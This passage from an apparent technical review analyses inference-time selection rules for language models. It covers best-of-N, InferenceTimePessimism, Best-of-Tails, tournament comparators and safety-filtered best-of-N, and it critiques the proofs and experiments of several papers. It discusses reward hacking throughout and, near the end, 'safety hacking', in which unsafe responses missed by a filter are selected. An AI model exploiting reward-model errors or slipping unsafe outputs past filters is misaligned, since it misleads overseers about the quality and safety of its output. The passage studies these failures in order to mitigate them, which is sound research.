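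Average reward has the opposite weakness, because it needs numbers that comparisons don't provide. We can't tell from a record of preferences whether D is worth 0 or −100. The usual training formula ties differences in score to how often labellers prefer one response, but this measures how consistently people agree, which is a poor guide to how much is at stake. Nearly everyone would prefer a clean sentence to the same sentence with a typo, just as they would prefer a safe dose to a lethal one, though far less depends on the typo.

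The number therefore has to come from another source, such as the damage done by an accident or a failed software release. Where such damage is possible, average reward is the better measure, and a good win rate is weak evidence that a rule is safe to use. For two acceptable poems or two polite emails, a numerical true reward may mean little beyond which one people prefer, and Sriraman and Block's case for win rate is strong.

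### Tests of the top-fraction rule

Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical, and no one appears to have published a test of their rule on a language model. The nearest result is from Gui and colleagues. Their soft rule also used only the ranks of the scores, and it helped mainly in the few cases where the highest scores were misleading.

Most existing experiments could not settle the dispute anyway, because they use questions with right or wrong answers. If the reference model is right with probability $p$ and a selection rule is right with probability $q$, the rule's win rate is

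$$\frac12 + \frac{q - p}{2}.$$

When every response is either right or wrong, win rate and average reward always rank two selection rules in the same order. They can disagree only when responses vary in quality by degree, as they do in open-ended writing. Huang and colleagues made one comparison of best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism in that setting, and the results were too noisy to show which was better.

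A researcher could first test the top-fraction rule without generating new responses. Yano and colleagues' existing collection could be used to calculate the rule's accuracy for any $M$ and check whether a value chosen on some problems works on others. The rule needs tuning just as best-of-N does, and even Sriraman and Block, who proposed it, expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever operators don't need a guarantee that holds as $N$ grows.

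## When is pessimism too cautious, and when does it fail?

Pessimism lowers reward whenever it rejects a response whose high score was accurate. In Huang and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B on GSM8K, pessimism prevented the harm that best-of-N caused with a weak reward model but lost part of the gain from a strong one. An operator would like to know in advance which case applies to a given prompt.

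### Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues propose judging this from the scores, separately for each prompt. They call best-of-N and soft best-of-N optimistic and InferenceTimePessimism pessimistic, and argue that the better choice depends on how many responses score close to the maximum. With scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, they model the gap between a score and the maximum, $U = 1 - \hat r$, by

$$\Pr(U \leq u) = u^{1/\kappa}.$$

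If $\kappa = 9$, 77% of responses score above 0.9. If $\kappa = 1/9$, only one in a billion does.

Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed and the second light-tailed, but they use "heavy-tailed" differently from Kwa and colleagues, for whom it meant that a few errors could be enormous. Here no score can exceed 1, and a heavy tail means that many responses score just below that limit. The name fits the transformed quantity $1/(1-\hat r)$, which has a heavy tail in the usual sense when many scores are close to 1.

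One argument is that selection should be optimistic when the reward distribution has a light tail, because high-scoring responses are then so rare that only a steep selection rule will pick them out. When the tail is heavy, selection should be pessimistic, because many responses score highly and a steep rule would choose among them based on small differences in score, where the reward model may be wrong.

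To move between the two, they use the Tsallis divergence, a family of divergences with an adjustable order $\alpha$. In the scaling that their proof uses, it is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\sum_y \pi(y)^\alpha\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha} - 1\right).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is the chi-squared divergence. With $\beta$ as the price of drift, Hsu and colleagues derive the weight

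$$w(y) = \left(1 + (\alpha-1)\,\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

A response's weight is exponential in its score near $\alpha = 1$ and linear at $\alpha = 2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 if the weighting is exponential. The ratio falls to 2.9 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 1.8 at $\alpha = 2$.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. It draws $N$ responses and scores them.
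2. It estimates $\kappa$ from the highest $K = \sqrt N$ scores with the Hill estimator, a statistical method from 1975. If $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score, the estimate is
$$\hat\kappa = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}.$$
3. It sets $\alpha = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa+\kappa_0)$, where the pivot $\kappa_0$ is usually the median of $\hat\kappa$ over all prompts.
4. It returns one of the $N$ responses at random, with chances proportional to the weights.

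The Hill estimator measures how much closer to the maximum the top $K$ scores are than the next one down. In the worked example, a score of exactly 1 would make the estimate infinite, so D scores 0.99 here. Suppose 100 draws contain one D, nine copies of C and many of B. Of the top ten scores, one is 0.01 below the maximum and nine are 0.2 below it, while the eleventh is 0.5 below. The estimate is $0.1\log 50 + 0.9\log 2.5 = 1.22$. With the pivot of 0.1 that Hsu and colleagues show for one dataset, $\alpha$ is 1.92. If this prompt were the median one, $\alpha$ would be 1.5.

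The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of roughly $\kappa/\sqrt K$, or 32% of its value with 100 samples and 18% with 1,024. Hsu and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable below about 50 samples or when the scores form several clusters.

### Upper bounds instead of regret

The theoretical case for Best-of-Tails starts from an upper bound on regret. Part of the bound is a constant that no selection rule can change. In the worked example this constant is about 1.7, already more than any possible regret, so the comparison between rules depends entirely on the remaining terms:

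$$2\exp\left(-\frac{N\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\max w}\right) + \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi} - \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The first term covers the error from drawing too few samples, the second limits how much the reward model can overrate the policy's responses, and the third is the gain in proxy reward. Hsu and colleagues compare these terms for the exponential and linear rules, but a rule with a smaller upper bound can still have larger regret.

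Apart from the sampling term, this expression is the floor $\hat J(\pi) - \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$ from the earlier discussion of the chi-squared penalty, with the sign reversed and a constant added. The policy with the highest floor always has the form of InferenceTimePessimism's target, whatever the distribution of scores. By this measure, InferenceTimePessimism with a well-chosen $\beta$ and enough samples does at least as well as the exponential rule, even when the tail is light. The claim is still partly right, because the best $\beta$ varies from prompt to prompt. The right amount of caution depends on the scores, but it also depends on the reward model's error $\varepsilon$.

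Two approximations in the proof also bias the comparison. For heavy tails, Hsu and colleagues use a formula for $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ that is far too large when the exponential rule is steep. At $\kappa = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it gives 3.5, while the exact value is 1.11. With this formula, the pessimistic rule has the smaller bound once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.02. With the exact values, $\varepsilon$ has to exceed about 0.46, which is close to the worst error possible for a reward model that gives every response 0.5. The exact value is low because a policy needs little drift to reach high scores when most responses already have them.

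For light tails, the proof uses $1 + 1/\beta$ as the largest weight under both the linear and exponential rules. The correct value for the exponential rule is $e^{1/\beta}$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 22,000 instead of 11. With this value, the sampling term alone stays above 1 until $N$ is well over 10,000, so the bound is not a reason to prefer optimism at ordinary sample sizes.

### The missing cut-off

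The pessimistic rule in this comparison also differs slightly from the one Huang and colleagues proposed. Their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, first subtracts a cut-off from every score, and the cut-off rises as $\beta$ gets smaller. Hsu and colleagues instead compute $1 + \hat r/\beta$ and divide by the total.

The two procedures give the same policy under the exponential rule, because subtracting a constant from every score divides every weight by the same factor. They give different policies when the weight is linear. An appendix to the paper mentions a shift that could serve as the cut-off, but the algorithm doesn't include it.

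A linear rule without a cut-off can't become greedy, because however small $\beta$ is, no response becomes more than $1/\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ times as likely as it is under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This limit is 2.6 times in the worked example. The table shows the policies for a very large sample, with D scoring 1 again. The first three rows use a $\beta$ close to zero, which gives each of these rules its highest true reward in the original example.

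| Rule | A | B | C | D | True reward | True reward if D is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, no cut-off | 0.262 | 0.524 | 0.188 | 0.026 | 0.465 | 0.428 |
| α = 1.5, no cut-off | 0.107 | 0.533 | 0.307 | 0.053 | 0.533 | 0.485 |
| α = 1.25, no cut-off | 0.011 | 0.344 | 0.507 | 0.138 | 0.580 | 0.549 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.840 | 0.160 | 0.672 | 0.552 |

The linear rule without a cut-off never exceeds 0.465, because it still returns A or B nearly 80% of the time. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the rule steeper and improves the result, but InferenceTimePessimism, which uses the same divergence as the linear rule and adds a cut-off, does better than any of these rules. The improvement from lowering $\alpha$ therefore doesn't show that full pessimism is too cautious. The rules rank in the same order on the floor, where the best values are 0.38 for the linear rule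 without a cut-off, 0.47 for the exponential rule and 0.51 for InferenceTimePessimism.

### Which rule did the experiments test?

Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-N, soft best-of-N and their version of InferenceTimePessimism. On GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, they paired three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with the four reward models that Huang and colleagues had used. They generated 4,096 responses per prompt and drew sets of up to 1,024 from them. For open-ended instructions, they used the 805 prompts in AlpacaFarm and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. There they used a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, as a substitute for true reward.

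In the reported experiments, best-of-N and soft best-of-N improved at first, then declined because of reward hacking as $N$ grew. The pessimistic rule avoided this but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward than the pessimistic rule and didn't decline at large $N$. For example, it beat all the other rules for Mistral-7B on MATH with GEMMA-RM. But it only matched best-of-N for a Llama model on MMLU with LLAMA-RM, and it behaved like the pessimistic rule for Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K with GEMMA-RM.

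Hsu and colleagues' complaint that pessimism stops improving early depends on which version of the pessimistic rule they ran. Their paper gives the rule's weight as $\hat r/\beta$ in the main text and $1 + \hat r/\beta$ in the appendix, neither with a cut-off. Two results suggest that the experiments also left out the cut-off. When they lowered $\beta$ to 0.001 with 1,024 samples, the pessimistic rule stayed stable, whereas with a cut-off it should have become almost as greedy as best-of-N. When they lowered the pivot until $\alpha$ was close to 2, Best-of-Tails approached the pessimistic rule's results, as it would if both lacked a cut-off.

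If so, the experiments show that Best-of-Tails improves on a weakened form of pessimism. In the first of those examples, Mistral-7B on MATH with GEMMA-RM, Huang and colleagues found that the original algorithm and best-of-N performed about equally at 8,192 samples, with accuracy gains of 46% and 47%. A fair test would run the original algorithm with a tuned $\beta$ on the same responses as Best-of-Tails.

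Best-of-Tails is convenient in practice because it sets $\alpha$ without any true rewards, though the operator still has to choose $\beta$. Without true rewards, $\alpha$ doesn't depend on how accurate the reward model is, so with the median as pivot, half of all prompts get an $\alpha$ above 1.5 and half below even when the reward model is nearly useless.

Yano and colleagues traced reward hacking to cases where wrong answers have more of the extremely high scores than correct ones do. The Hill estimate also doesn't measure this difference, because it pools the scores of all responses. It can therefore be identical on two prompts that need opposite treatment, as it is on the two versions of the worked example.

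### When plausible reward functions disagree

Strict pessimism can also leave a rule with no response to return. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows this in a setting without a ready-made reward model, where every response is either acceptable or unacceptable. A learner has training prompts, each with several sampled responses labeled acceptable or not, and it knows a family of reward functions that contains the true one. For a new prompt, it draws several responses and must pick an acceptable one.

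The pessimistic learner keeps every reward function that both agrees with the training labels and accepts at least one of the newly sampled responses. It then returns a response that all of these functions accept.

Pessimism works well in the first of two cases. Suppose the responses recommend one of five doses of a medicine, numbered from lowest to highest. Each patient can take any dose up to a limit, which differs between patients, and earlier patients reveal nothing about a new one's limit. The responses drawn for a new patient recommend doses 3 and 4, and there are enough draws that at least one is almost certainly acceptable. Any limit that allows dose 4 also allows dose 3, so every plausible function accepts dose 3. A function with a limit of 3 rejects dose 4. The pessimistic learner therefore returns dose 3, which is safe.

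Learning a yes-or-no reward function in advance and applying it to the draws does much worse here. Suppose the reference model recommends only the highest acceptable dose and the next one up, equally often, and the highest acceptable dose is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. When both doses are among the draws, no fixed yes-or-no function picks the right one more than five times in eight on average. With more doses, this limit approaches one half. A numerical score that falls as the dose rises would solve this example, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether numerical scores are enough in general.

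In the second case, each prompt has two possible responses, a standard answer and an alternative. On every prompt except one, the standard answer is acceptable, and the alternative may or may not be. On the exceptional prompt, the roles are reversed. There are infinitely many prompts, and the learner doesn't know which is the exception.

Suppose a prompt is absent from the training data and the draws include both responses. One plausible function accepts only the standard answer, while another, for which this prompt is the exception, accepts only the alternative. No response satisfies every plausible function, so the pessimistic learner has nothing to return. Yet a much simpler rule, returning the standard answer on every unfamiliar prompt, would be wrong on at most one prompt.

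The worst-case rule for ensembles has a milder version of this problem. If one member accepts only the standard answer and another accepts only the alternative, the lowest score is zero for both responses, so the rule has to break the tie arbitrarily. The average would favour the standard answer, because nearly every plausible function accepts it. InferenceTimePessimism and the rules that subtract a penalty always return a response, so they can't fail in exactly this way. But a large enough penalty could also hide a difference that the evidence supports.

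### A tournament in place of pessimism

Hanneke and colleagues compare responses instead of searching for one that is certainly acceptable. They use the training data to learn a comparator, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts which is acceptable when exactly one of them is. For a new prompt, the learner compares every pair of sampled responses and returns the one that wins the most comparisons.

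The tournament succeeds if the comparator is right about every pair that contains one acceptable and one unacceptable response. Suppose the draws include $G$ acceptable and $B$ unacceptable responses, with $G$ at least 1. Each acceptable response beats all $B$ unacceptable ones, so it has at least $B$ wins. Each unacceptable response can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it has at most $B-1$ wins. The winner is therefore acceptable, however the comparator ranks two responses of the same kind.

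An accurate comparator is easy to find in both cases above. In the first case it selects the lower dose, and in the second it selects the standard answer unless the training data show that the prompt is an exception.

The guarantee requires a very accurate comparator, though. If each draw is acceptable with probability at least $\gamma$ and the learner may fail with probability $\eta$, it needs about $\frac1\gamma\log\frac2\eta$ draws. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, that is 37 draws and 666 comparisons per prompt. To keep comparison errors from adding more than 2.5 percentage points to the failure rate, the proof requires the comparator to be wrong on no more than about four pairs in 100,000. A tournament can still succeed despite many errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for comparators about as accurate as the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

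Hanneke and colleagues also prove that learning from a finite amount of data is possible if and only if the family of reward functions has a finite *alignment dimension*. This is the largest number of response pairs for which the family allows every combination of winners. For three pairs, for example, the family must contain functions that produce all eight combinations. The dimension is 0 for the doses, where the lower dose can never be the only unacceptable one, and 1 for the family with a single exception.

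Pessimism can fail on a family of reward functions that another method can learn. The theory covers only yes-or-no rewards, error-free marks and families that contain the true reward function. Extending it to numerical rewards that the learner knows only through preferences, the usual situation for reward models, is an open problem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* also relies on comparisons, but it takes the reward model as given and does not examine what data could produce one.

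### When a safety filter makes mistakes too

Many systems use a safety model to discard unsafe responses before a reward model ranks the rest, but some unsafe responses get through. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that the selected response can be likely to be unsafe even when the safety model misses very few unsafe responses. This happens if the reward model gives the missed responses more of the extremely high scores than it gives the safe ones. Both models can have small average errors and still produce this result when $N$ is large.

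Suppose that D in the worked example is unsafe and that a filter catches 90% of responses of this type, so D makes up only 0.1% of the responses that pass. Best-of-N over 1,000 passing responses would still return D 64% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism with $\beta = 0.03$ would return it 1.7% of the time, however many samples it drew, which is 17 times the rate from choosing at random among the passing responses.

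Wachi and colleagues prove that any rule that stays close to the distribution of filtered responses, as measured by the chi-squared divergence, can increase the share of unsafe responses only by a bounded amount. Such a rule can't remove the unsafe responses that the filter let through, because it can't distinguish them from the safe ones.

Their experiments with language models only partly agree with this. With one reward model, best-of-N became less safe as $N$ grew, while a pessimistic rule with a cut-off kept the rate of unsafe responses closer to that of a random choice. With a second reward model, best-of-N became safer as $N$ grew, and at the largest $N$ the pessimistic rule returned unsafe responses more often than best-of-N did. The second reward model tended to rank safe responses above unsafe ones, so choosing its top-scored response removed some of the filter's mistakes. The pessimistic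 rule held back from the top score and therefore kept more of those mistakes.

A rule designed only for reward error can't guarantee safety in a system that filters responses. The rule uses the filtered responses as a trusted baseline and measures drift from them, so a policy with no drift can still return every kind of unsafe response that the filter missed. Reducing those responses requires a better filter or a reward model that reliably gives unsafe responses low scores.
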